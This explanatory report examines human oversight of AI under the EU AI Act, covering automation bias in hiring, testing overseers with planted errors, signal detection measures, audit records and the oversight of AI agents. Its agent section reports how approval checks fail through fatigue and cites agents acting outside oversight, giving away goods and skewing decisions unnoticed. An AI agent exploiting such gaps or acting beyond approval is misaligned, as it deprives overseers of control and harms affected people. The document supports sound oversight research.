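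Whether explanations help depends on their form. In a study of 457 clinicians, a systematically biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

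A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no significant gain. Such a list looks balanced but can mislead more than a diagnosis given alone. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 percent for a wrong diagnosis that came without the list. Step-by-step reasoning may have succeeded partly because the model itself was right more often when it reasoned this way. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from it in cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

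Deciding before seeing the output makes sense because a number seen early pulls later judgement towards it. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think for themselves first partly counters this effect, but also makes them less accepting of the system. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's opinion first, and scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so keeping to their own answers probably lowered their scores more than independence raised them. Deciding first suits the hiring tool better, because its low scores have a known fault that a recruiter can hear for herself.

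The order in which the human and the AI answer can also influence the AI. When doctors entered their own answers first, the AI's output included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI answered first. An employer that wants two independent opinions should keep the recruiter's rating out of the tool until the tool has produced its score.

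A signal for each case may work better than a general warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw a note on the model's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light and numerical rating based on the average of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the note and the ratings separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The other models may also be better at spotting planted errors than errors they would all make themselves, in which case the light would be green for a wrong answer.

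There is less evidence for slower work and rotation. Laux and Ruschemeier list a slower pace and simpler tasks among proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in US courts, but they note that automation bias is mainly a problem of attention. Rotation could interrupt "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking after a long run without bad consequences, but none of the experiments above tested rotation. Inexperienced readers did worst with the mammograms, so an employer that rotates staff should rotate experienced recruiters.

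### When remedies make people distrust sound outputs

Each remedy can make people too suspicious. The table lists likely ways this could happen with the hiring tool. These are inferences, not measured effects.

| Remedy | Why recruiters might reject sound scores | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and courses | They hear only about failures | Report how often the tool is right, and for whom |
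| Practice on errors | A drill full of faults makes the tool look worse than it is | Mix in sound scores and state the real error rate |
| Explanations | A sound score may come with a clumsy explanation | Let them check the recording |
| Deciding first | They defend a rating they have already written down | Let them change it without penalty |
| Signal for each case | A red light may appear beside a sound score | Test the signal separately from the tool |
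| Slower pace | They have longer to find reasons for a preference | Give them written criteria |
| Rotation | Newcomers overrule what they don't yet understand | Have old and new staff work together for a while |

Whether making people more suspicious of a system helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a remedy raises the share of wrong outputs that people catch from 40 to 60 percent, but also raises the share of correct outputs they reject from 5 to 10 percent. If 30 of 100 outputs are wrong, people catch six more errors and make 3.5 new ones, so the remedy helps. If only ten are wrong, they catch two more and make 4.5 new ones, so it does harm.

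The trials described above planted errors in 30 to 50 percent of the relevant cases. A remedy that works in these trials by making people more sceptical in general could fail with a system that is right 95 percent of the time. Remedies that direct attention to particular cases, such as a warning about poor audio, are less likely to fail this way.

The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do. A recruiter who wrongly overrules a low score wastes an hour on an interview, while one who wrongly accepts it deprives someone of a chance at the job. An employer can reasonably tolerate a good deal of unnecessary suspicion of low scores, but the same suspicion of high scores could deny a suitable applicant an interview.

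### Who is responsible for automation bias

Employers control most of these measures, but the AI Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which binds developers. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they argue that it assigns responsibility badly. Research links automation bias to the system's interface and instructions, which the developer controls, but also to workload, tiredness, training, accountability and the social environment, which the deployer largely controls.

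They propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26(2) should include help in resisting it. A deployer would then have to address the causes of automation bias that it controls. For example, an employer that gave its recruiters 200 files to clear by Friday couldn't defend itself by pointing to the developer's paragraph on automation bias.

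This reading is persuasive for workload. It is less persuasive for measures such as hiding the score, which reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, because the Act requires only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier respond that oversight must be "effective", so a developer that only issues a warning hasn't done enough. Courts don't have to accept that argument. If they reject it, a warning alone could be enough to comply, and the evidence on warnings shows how that could harm applicants.

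Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the Act's silence on excessive distrust could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep the power to decide.

If a developer uses the exemption in Article 6(3) for a tool that only checks recruiters' finished assessments, and recruiters defer to it anyway, nobody has a duty under Article 14 or 26 to counter that deference.

Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that developers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. They suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. This would be better than writing one remedy into law, because the effects of explanations vary so much with their format. But a firm with one recruiter can't follow the psychological literature, so the developer should do most of that work and pass on the findings.

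The developer could also state in its instructions the workload at which it tested oversight, for example "five interviews an hour, for no more than four hours a day". An employer that must follow the instructions could plan around that limit, and a recruiter with 200 files due by Friday could cite it to her manager.

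## Test whether the oversight works and keep proof

An employer can choose experienced recruiters, protect their time and train them on the tool's real faults, and still not know whether they catch its errors. Asking the recruiters isn't enough, because people can miss a fault and still be confident in the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent, which sometimes wrote code with a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the automatic checks that participants had to run, though the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

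### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test for compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that somebody has told the recruiter about automation bias. In the second, an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and overrule the outputs they should.

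| | Checklist | Experiment with real overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Perhaps a day or two of an auditor's time | Staff time, prepared cases and somebody trained in research on people |
| What it can show | A control, course or procedure exists | How many errors these people catch with this tool, and which design helps them |
| How it misleads | Every box can have a tick although nobody catches anything | People may be more alert than usual, and the test errors may be easier than real ones |

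Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist also has no natural end, because an auditor could always add items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Even a long list can miss the item that determines whether the oversight works. The recruiter may have a stop button, a training certificate and full authority, but if each recording takes a minute to load in another program, she may stop opening them.

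Experiments give better evidence, but their results may not hold for other staff or another tool. A single experiment also rarely settles a general question, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most. Langer and colleagues think legal requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

They suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That seems too lenient for a high-risk system, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong about whether people catch errors. Every employer using such a system should run at least a small test. The EDPS says its own checklist isn't a formal compliance tool, but one item on it is regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, so an employer can't honestly tick every box without some testing.

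### A procedure that combines them

The employer can use a checklist to find obvious obstacles and an experiment to find the rest.

1. **Check the conditions.** Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, can notice it, interpret it correctly and are able to act, and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances. When they documented their hiring example in this way, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.
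2. **Plant known errors** among sound outputs, at the normal workload.
3. **Measure** how many errors the overseers catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly overrule.
4. **Change the design** where the results are poor.
5. **Repeat** the test with new errors.

The employer has to decide what counts as success before it starts testing. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or they and the system together do better than either would alone. To test the third aim, the employer needs some recruiters to assess the same interviews without the tool. The EDPS recommends periodic tests without the system, which would also show whether recruiters are losing their own skill.

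For the hiring tool, a planted error could be a good interview with a garbled transcript and a low score, much like AESIA's forced errors. The recruiter should disregard the score because the transcript is plainly wrong. The employer could use actors or consenting former applicants and put the recordings into the ordinary queue. Recruiters should know that such tests happen, but not when.

Which errors an employer plants can determine the result of the test. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed one hidden fault in 8 percent of attempts and another in 75 percent. An employer that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how well its oversight works. The compliance officer should choose the errors from complaints, audits and the developer's list of known faults. The head of personnel should not choose them, because it is their procedure that is being tested.

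The spacing of errors may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task where the code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people faced that second sequence, so the result is only suggestive. If alertness does fade this quickly, a test with many errors close together will overstate how many errors recruiters catch in normal use, when most of the tool's scores are sound.

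When recruiters miss an error, the employer needs to know where they went wrong. In 65 of the 71 attempts, the programmers did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but only 35 produced evidence that could reveal the fault, and in five of those they misread it. Recruiters could fail in similar ways. If they never opened the recording, the employer could ask the developer to put it beside the score. If they listened to the wrong two minutes, the tool could mark the passages where transcription was uncertain. If they heard the fault and accepted the score anyway, the problem may be their authority or pay. The employer can then try the change with a randomly chosen half of the recruiters and compare the two groups.

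Telling people their results may also help. After the programmers saw how they had done in the first half of the experiment, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. More of their checks were aimed at the right thing, though they didn't check more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain, since one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

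Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat a test. The EDPS recommends reassessing oversight whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. A reasonable rule would be to run a full test before first use and after any change to the scoring, the screen or the workload, and to test each new recruiter on ten planted errors. Ten cases are too few to measure a recruiter's ability precisely. But if experienced colleagues catch 60 percent of such errors, an equally able recruiter would catch two or fewer out of ten in only about one test in 80, so a result that poor is a good reason to investigate.

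### Ability and readiness to object

The share of errors an overseer catches is a poor measure on its own, because a recruiter who overrules every score will catch every error. Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people recognise faint signals such as tones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers, separating their sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (the readiness to report an error on given evidence).

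Faulty outputs make the recruiter more suspicious on average, but a sound score can look odd and a faulty one can look normal. She objects when her suspicion passes her personal threshold. If she lowers that threshold, she catches more errors but also overrules more sound outputs. She can catch more errors without overruling more sound outputs, or overrule fewer sound outputs without missing more errors, only if sound and faulty outputs become easier to tell apart, for example because she can now hear the recording.

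Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseers correct 30 of these but also make 38 of the 950 right ones wrong. That leaves 20 of the original errors and adds 38 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 58, even though the overseers corrected 60 percent of the errors and introduced errors into only 4 percent of the right outputs.

Whether the oversight was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a wrongful override does one unit of harm and a missed error does three. Without overseers, the total harm is 50 × 3 = 150 units. With them it is 20 × 3 + 38 = 98, about a third less, not counting their pay. The overseers reduce the total harm as long as a missed error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongful override.

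The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound outputs overruled), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Here it is 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0. The next table shows what would happen if overseers with the same sensitivity were less or more willing to object, and if their sensitivity rose to 2.5.

| Overseers | Errors caught, of 50 | Sound outputs spoiled, of 950 | Errors afterwards | Total cost |
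|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Slow to object | 24 | 19 | 45 | 97 |
| As in the example | 30 | 38 | 58 | 98 |
| Quick to object | 38 | 95 | 107 | 131 |
| More able, same share of sound outputs spoiled | 39 | 38 | 49 | 71 |

The quick overseers have the best detection rate of the three groups with equal ability, but they leave almost twice as many errors as the original example. If a missed error were ten times as bad as a wrongful override, though, they would be the best of the three, with a weighted error total of 215 compared with 238 and 279. The employer therefore can't choose a sensible threshold without deciding how much worse a missed error is than a wrongful override. It has an incentive to set that ratio too low, because it pays for unnecessary interviews itself, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful rejection. The ratio belongs in the employer's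 written record of its choices, where an inspector can dispute it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) contains a similar calculation for AI models that check other models' work. Showing the checkers a detailed account of how the work was done reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4 percent to zero, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39 to 60 percent. The detailed account was therefore worthwhile only if missing an error was at least about 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Human checkers may respond differently, but employers should still follow the paper's recommendation to track false alarms on work known to be good.

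Experiments on people have also separated the ability to spot unjust decisions from the readiness to flag them. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, taught online participants a rule for deciding who deserved a pay rise. The participants then judged 256 decisions by a fictional panel and flagged those that might be biased. They were readier to flag a refusal than a grant, whether or not the decision broke the rule. Across the first three studies, how much harm a decision did strongly affected participants' readiness to flag it, but only slightly affected their ability to tell just decisions from unjust ones. Participants were also readier to flag decisions that fitted the stereotype, such as refusing a woman a rise.

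Recruiters might similarly question low scores more readily than high ones, so the employer should plant some scores that are too low and some that are too high. Jakob and colleagues observe that training people to recognise evidence is the wrong remedy if the problem is how much evidence they demand before they object.

### How much a small test can tell

If overseers detect 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95 percent range for their true detection rate runs from roughly 46 to 74 percent. In the worked case, that would put the total cost between 119 and 77. Both figures are better than 150, so the test would still support having overseers, but it wouldn't support a claim that a new screen had raised detection from 55 to 60 percent. Even with 200 planted errors, the range would be about 53 to 67 percent.

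Wrongful overrides are harder to measure because they are rarer. Suppose the test also includes 50 sound outputs and recruiters wrongly overrule two of them. The observed rate is 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 14 percent, or between 5 and 130 spoiled outputs out of 950. With 130 spoiled outputs, the total cost would be 190, and the employer would do better without overseers. With 200 sound outputs and eight wrongful overrides, the range narrows to about 2 to 8 percent. The total cost would then be between 79 and 136, if detection really is 60 percent.

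A test with 50 planted errors and 200 sound outputs takes 50 hours at 12 minutes per interview, and costs €2,250 at €45 an hour. Ten recruiters could each do five hours. The employer should spread the errors among them because the ranges above assume independent cases, and if one tired recruiter judged all 50, the result would mostly reflect her own performance.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

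Unfairness is harder to judge than a garbled transcript, which anyone can hear is wrong. In the earlier example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the tool invited three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 percent, which is below the developer's minimum of 80 percent. The compliance officer has to decide whether that is unfair, and she could look for the answer in three places.

The employer must follow the developer's instructions for use, so if they require an investigation when women's selection rate is below 80 percent of men's, the officer has to investigate. The instructions don't require her to find that the result was unfair. The developer chose the 80 percent threshold itself, and if 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men were selected, a ratio of 75 percent, chance could easily explain the gap. If somebody drew seven of those twenty names at random, three or fewer would be women half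 the time. With 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 100,000 rounds.

The employer could also examine the seven invitations, decide that the process was fair and let the round continue. This will often settle the matter in practice, because the officer or her supervisor has to judge what the number means. But the employer has an interest in the answer, and its opinion doesn't bind a court.

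Discrimination law binds the employer, and Laux and Ruschemeier are surely right that it prevails over the developer's statistic, but it gives the officer no fixed figure to apply. She can sensibly use the 80 percent threshold to decide when to investigate, the recordings and the employer's written criteria to find out what happened, and legal advice to decide whether it was lawful.

This also limits what a test can measure. Jakob and colleagues could count right and wrong answers only because they had set the rule for pay rises themselves. Langer, Baum and Schlicker likewise accept that anyone testing how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard. An employer that tests its compliance officer against the 80 percent threshold learns how well she spots departures from that threshold, and should describe the result that way.

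The employer can avoid part of the problem by testing consistency. It could have two actors give the same answers, one with a Polish accent and one without, and compare how recruiters treat them. Whatever standard of merit the recruiters hold, the accent shouldn't change the result unless it matters for the job. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is through another, so even this test may not be enough in court proceedings.

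### Records that show real review

Tests are occasional, so between them the employer depends on records of ordinary work. The number of overrides is the easiest to collect but one of the least informative, because it does not show how many were justified. In the worked case, the overseers made 68 overrides, of which 30 were justified, and 58 errors remained. Another team with the same override rate of 6.8 percent could make only five justified overrides and leave 108 errors.

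A very low rejection rate can mean that the tool is good or that the recruiter is inattentive. A high rate, according to DLA Piper, may point to a poorly calibrated system, inadequate training or a confusing screen. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining these rates with the reasons for rejecting outputs, the time spent on reviews and a close reading of individual cases.

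| Record | What it can show | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | A 12-minute interview that was open for 40 seconds had no full review | A file can stay open while the recruiter makes coffee |
| What was on the screen | Whether she could have seen the fault | She may not have looked at it |
| Reasons, written at the time | What she considered | She may paste in the same sentence every time |
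| Reversals by a second reviewer or on appeal | Which errors she missed | Reviewers can share her mistakes, and few applicants may appeal |

Time spent is better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was done properly. Programmers who fixed a hidden fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but this doesn't mean that slow reviewers are careful. Counting clicks would be a worse test, since people spent a larger share of the time not typing in the successful attempts, probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, so employers have little justification for recording such intrusive data.

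Organisations are most likely to lack a record of what the recruiter saw. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that she overrode it, but may not be able to show what information she had, which confidence score and model version were involved, or whether she could still have intervened. Another participant, Royce Priem, replies that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can reconstruct them later unless the system captured them then.

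A third participant expects AI monitoring tools to collect most of this evidence. These tools can store the score, the software version and the time, but they can't supply a recruiter's reasons if she never wrote any down. An explanation she writes after a complaint will tend to fit the outcome. For the hiring tool, the log should therefore keep the transcript and score as they appeared, the software version, whether she played the recording and for how long, her reason, and whether the rejection had already gone out.

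Somebody then has to read the records. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10 percent, including both favourable and unfavourable ones. In a round with 370 rejections and 30 invitations, a 10 percent audit would cover 37 rejections and three invitations. A second recruiter who hasn't seen the scores could assess those 40 interviews in eight hours.

Like the number of overrides, the number of appeals can be misleading, because applicants may not know they can appeal or may fear that a complaint will count against them next time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking whether people can actually use the procedure, how many objections succeed, whether the same fault recurs and whether a different person re-examines the case.

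### Proving automation bias in court

Suppose a rejected applicant learns that her transcript was garbled and sues, claiming that the recruiter simply followed the score. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for is a state of mind, but courts already rule on states of mind, such as intent in criminal law. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that a warning alone isn't enough, somebody has to check whether the warning worked, and proof that automation bias occurred could be evidence of a breach.

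One decision will rarely provide such proof, because the recruiter may have watched the interview and honestly found it weak. Even a good experiment may not settle whether the score changed the outcome for this applicant. Suppose it shows that recruiters reject a particular interview 40 percent of the time without a score and 70 percent of the time when they see a low one. The score has a large effect, but 40 of every 70 rejections after a low score would have happened anyway, assuming that a low score never makes a recruiter more likely to invite the applicant. The chance that the score made the difference for this applicant is therefore 30 in 70, or about 43 percent, which is less than even.

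Laux and Ruschemeier say that repeated decisions are better evidence, but that re-enacting them for a lawsuit would probably be too slow and expensive. They suggest that standardised tests for automation bias might one day reduce the cost, but they are cautious because psychologists still disagree about how well the Implicit Association Test, a well-known test for unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

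They consider expert testimony the most practical route for now. A psychologist could examine the recruiters' working conditions, including what the employer told them about automation bias, how heavy their workload was and how the screen presented the score. She could also check the time stamps for signs of inattention. If the recruiter confirmed 140 of 150 low scores in under a minute each, she could explain that nobody can assess a 12-minute interview at that speed. This wouldn't prove what the recruiter was thinking, but the applicant may not need to prove that. Evidence that nobody really reviewed the interview could support a claim that the employer failed to give its overseer the necessary support, or that the decision was in effect fully automated.

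The expert's background and employer may matter. The EU Court of Justice relies heavily on what the parties submit, and in earlier cases involving uncertain science it has considered experts' credentials, their field and whether they worked for public or private institutions. An employer would therefore be wise to have someone independent design its tests, or at least check them, before any dispute arises. The results could still be used against the employer. If a test in March showed that recruiters missed most of the garbled transcripts and the employer had changed nothing by September, an applicant rejected in between would have a much stronger case.

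## Oversee AI agents and systems that change in use

So far, the recruiter has seen a finished score and had a chance to overrule it. An AI agent gives her fewer such chances. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal through many steps, most of which it chooses itself, and it often operates other software to carry them out. An agent asked to fill a vacancy might search a database, write to candidates, book interviews and send rejections while the recruiter is away from her desk.

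Harm that builds up gradually may be harder to deal with than an agent's speed. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. It declines meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, a disproportionate number of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have accepted this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

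An agent's uses are also open-ended. The same product can book travel and rank job applicants, so nobody can list in advance everything an overseer should look out for. An agent may also act entirely outside its oversight, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

### How Articles 14 and 26 apply to agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The oversight duties apply to an agent, as to any other AI system, if it is high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An employer therefore probably couldn't avoid the duties by splitting recruitment among four agents that each do a harmless-looking part.

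Nannini and colleagues find Article 14 flexible enough to work in many cases. Oversight has to suit the risks and the level of autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance. But if an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards isn't enough. The agent then needs confirmation requests, undo functions where possible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. Nannini and colleagues want the software around the model to enforce these limits, because written instructions to the model aren't a reliable safeguard.

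Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more doubtful in *Regulating AI Agents*. In their view, Article 14 assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it. An automatic shut-off works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it. They describe an agent that lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Few people would have written a shut-off rule for that behaviour. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state, and there may be none once an email has gone out. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may also know too little about the model to explain the agent's limits to overseers.

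Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 26 doesn't require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that developers specify. The opposite reading, from In Principle, fits better with deployers' duty to follow the instructions for use.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the poor fit means policymakers need to change course. Nannini and colleagues instead think that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace doesn't meet the Act's requirements, so its developer can't lawfully sell it. For a recruitment agent, that would apply from December 2027. Their reading puts the burden on developers, who would have to hold back products until someone can trace what those products do. Loosening the law to suit agents would leave more of the risk with job applicants.

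### Approve, limit, watch or review

People stop reading permission requests when they have to approve every step, so this design is less strict than it looks. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

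An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that it let through, so adding human review to the check would have helped very little in this experiment. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own code. Simon Willison, who writes about software, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't work but points out that the check misses 11 percent. The check also couldn't replace the human overseers that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems.

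Some users turn off requests to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 incident reports to weaknesses in user review. In 80 reports, the agent acted without an approval request, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

A company can instead require approval only for selected actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions and logs them, notifies the user of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking costly or irreversible ones. This approach fails if somebody puts an action in the wrong tier. The approval requirements can also loosen over time, because the guide suggests that an agent could stop asking about actions the user always approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,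 warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. In that case, the agent would stop asking about actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

Limits set before an agent runs don't depend on anyone's attention during the run, unless they require the agent to ask for approval. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 35 people wrote rules for an agent, which then attempted seven actions that went too far. Most of the rules required the agent to ask first, including 31 of the 35 rules about money. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. An average of 4.2 of the seven actions went ahead per person, compared with 3.2 in a group that was asked about every one. A rule that forbids an action outright avoids this problem, but only if somebody thought of the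 action beforehand.

Experienced users often prefer live monitoring, in which they let the agent run and stop it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work) to about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had already received enough help. Monitoring may also weaken other checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesises that people who watch and interrupt an agent read its approval requests less closely.

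Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

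Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is the best way to find patterns such as the declined meetings, but it can't take back an email the agent has sent. It also requires records, and only 20 percent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Move human judgement to before the run

Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests for permission. People seem to think harder about a plan than about a single step, though some users may simply prefer a different approach. Baum and colleagues propose moving more human judgement to the planning stage, and call this anticipatory oversight.

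Before the run, the person in charge writes an agenda with four kinds of content:

- the agent's purposes, and which comes first if they conflict;
- what the agent may and may not do;
- the values and commitments that should guide it where the rules give no answer;
- the conditions under which it must hand over to a person.

After the run, the research leader compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda for next time. She might add that a student's request for supervision takes priority over a journalist's request for an interview.

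This approach also helps show who is responsible. If she carelessly left out supervision or never read the record, she is at fault. If she did her part but the software didn't bind the agent to the agenda, the developer is responsible. If harm occurs even though everyone did their part, she still owes the students an explanation but doesn't necessarily deserve blame.

Article 14 calls for oversight while a system is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that work done before a run counts as such oversight, because preparing a run and inspecting it are parts of operating an agent. This is convincing for an employer that revises its agenda every week while the agent is in service, but much less so for a document written at launch and never opened again.

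An agenda alone would probably not be enough in either case, because Article 14 also requires the ability to override and stop a system. Baum and colleagues accept this and treat the agenda as a complement to live intervention. An agenda also doesn't make a rejection less automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody has examined the applicant's case.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre". Their account assumes that one person is in charge, and they say it needs further work before it covers organisations, which most deployers are. They doubt that current agents can meet their technical requirements, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait until agents can meet them.

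### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month. Its agent reads each one, matches it with an order, checks the bank details, assigns the cost to a budget, schedules the payment and sends it. Such an agent isn't normally high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply, but the company still has reason to oversee it to protect its own money. Nannini and colleagues also cite advice from Spain's data protection authority that an agent shouldn't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action affecting individuals without human oversight. An invoice agent can easily combine all three, because it opens files from strangers, reads bank details and pays self-employed people.

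This month, a fraudster posing as a supplier asks the company to pay €18,000 into a new account. A real supplier also sends 12 invoices of €4,900 each for work nobody ordered, knowing that the company doesn't require an order below €5,000. The table shows what might happen under each design.

| Design | Staff time per month | New account, €18,000 | Twelve small invoices, €58,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
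| Approve all 6,000 steps, 20 seconds each | 33 hours | Easy to miss among so many requests | Each looks normal |
| Approve payments of €5,000 or more and new bank details: 80 cases, 6 minutes each | 8 hours | A person checks it | All 12 go through |
| Ban changes to bank details and cap each supplier at €10,000 a month | 2 hours to maintain the limits | The agent can't pay it | The agent stops after two |
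| Watch live with a stop button | About 160 hours | Caught only if the watcher notices in time | Probably missed, because the invoices arrive over weeks |
| Review 30 payments and each supplier's total afterwards | 5 hours | Found too late, if at all | Found after payment |

The cap is the only design that limits the loss from the small invoices before most of the money has gone. It would also delay payment to an honest builder who is owed €40,000, so somebody has to deal with exceptions. It wouldn't catch a supplier who bills 12 hours for 8 hours' work.

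The company should therefore combine several designs. The agent works within the limits, an accountant decides on the exceptions, and payments leave once a day at four o'clock. Suppliers wait a few hours longer, but the accountant can stop any payment on the day's list before it leaves. While she checks one payment, the agent can continue with invoices that don't depend on it. Nannini and colleagues recommend this arrangement so that oversight doesn't become a bottleneck. Oversight takes 14.5 hours a month if there are 60 exceptions at six minutes each, the daily list takes ten minutes on each of 21 working days, and the monthly review takes five hours. That is less than half the time needed to approve every step.

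The monthly review should cover more than fraud. It might show that large suppliers wait 12 days for payment and small ones wait 34, because small firms often forget the order number and the agent sets their invoices aside. The agent has broken no limit, and the company may benefit from paying late, so it has little reason to notice. The company could add to the agenda a requirement that the agent ask for a missing order number within a day.

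The agenda should also restrict the agent to invoices. If the sales department used it to judge which self-employed customers are creditworthy, the company could take on the developer's duties, like the personnel department that ranked CVs with a general-purpose assistant.

### Systems that change after release

Ordinary AI systems change too, for example when the developer of the hiring tool retrains it every month.

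Laux argued in 2023 that such changes blur the line between developer and user. The customer receives something more like a continuing service than a finished product, and new data or feedback from use can lead to further development. He therefore wanted Article 14 to remain open to application at all major stages of a system's life. Developers would take on oversight duties case by case, where there would otherwise be a gap.

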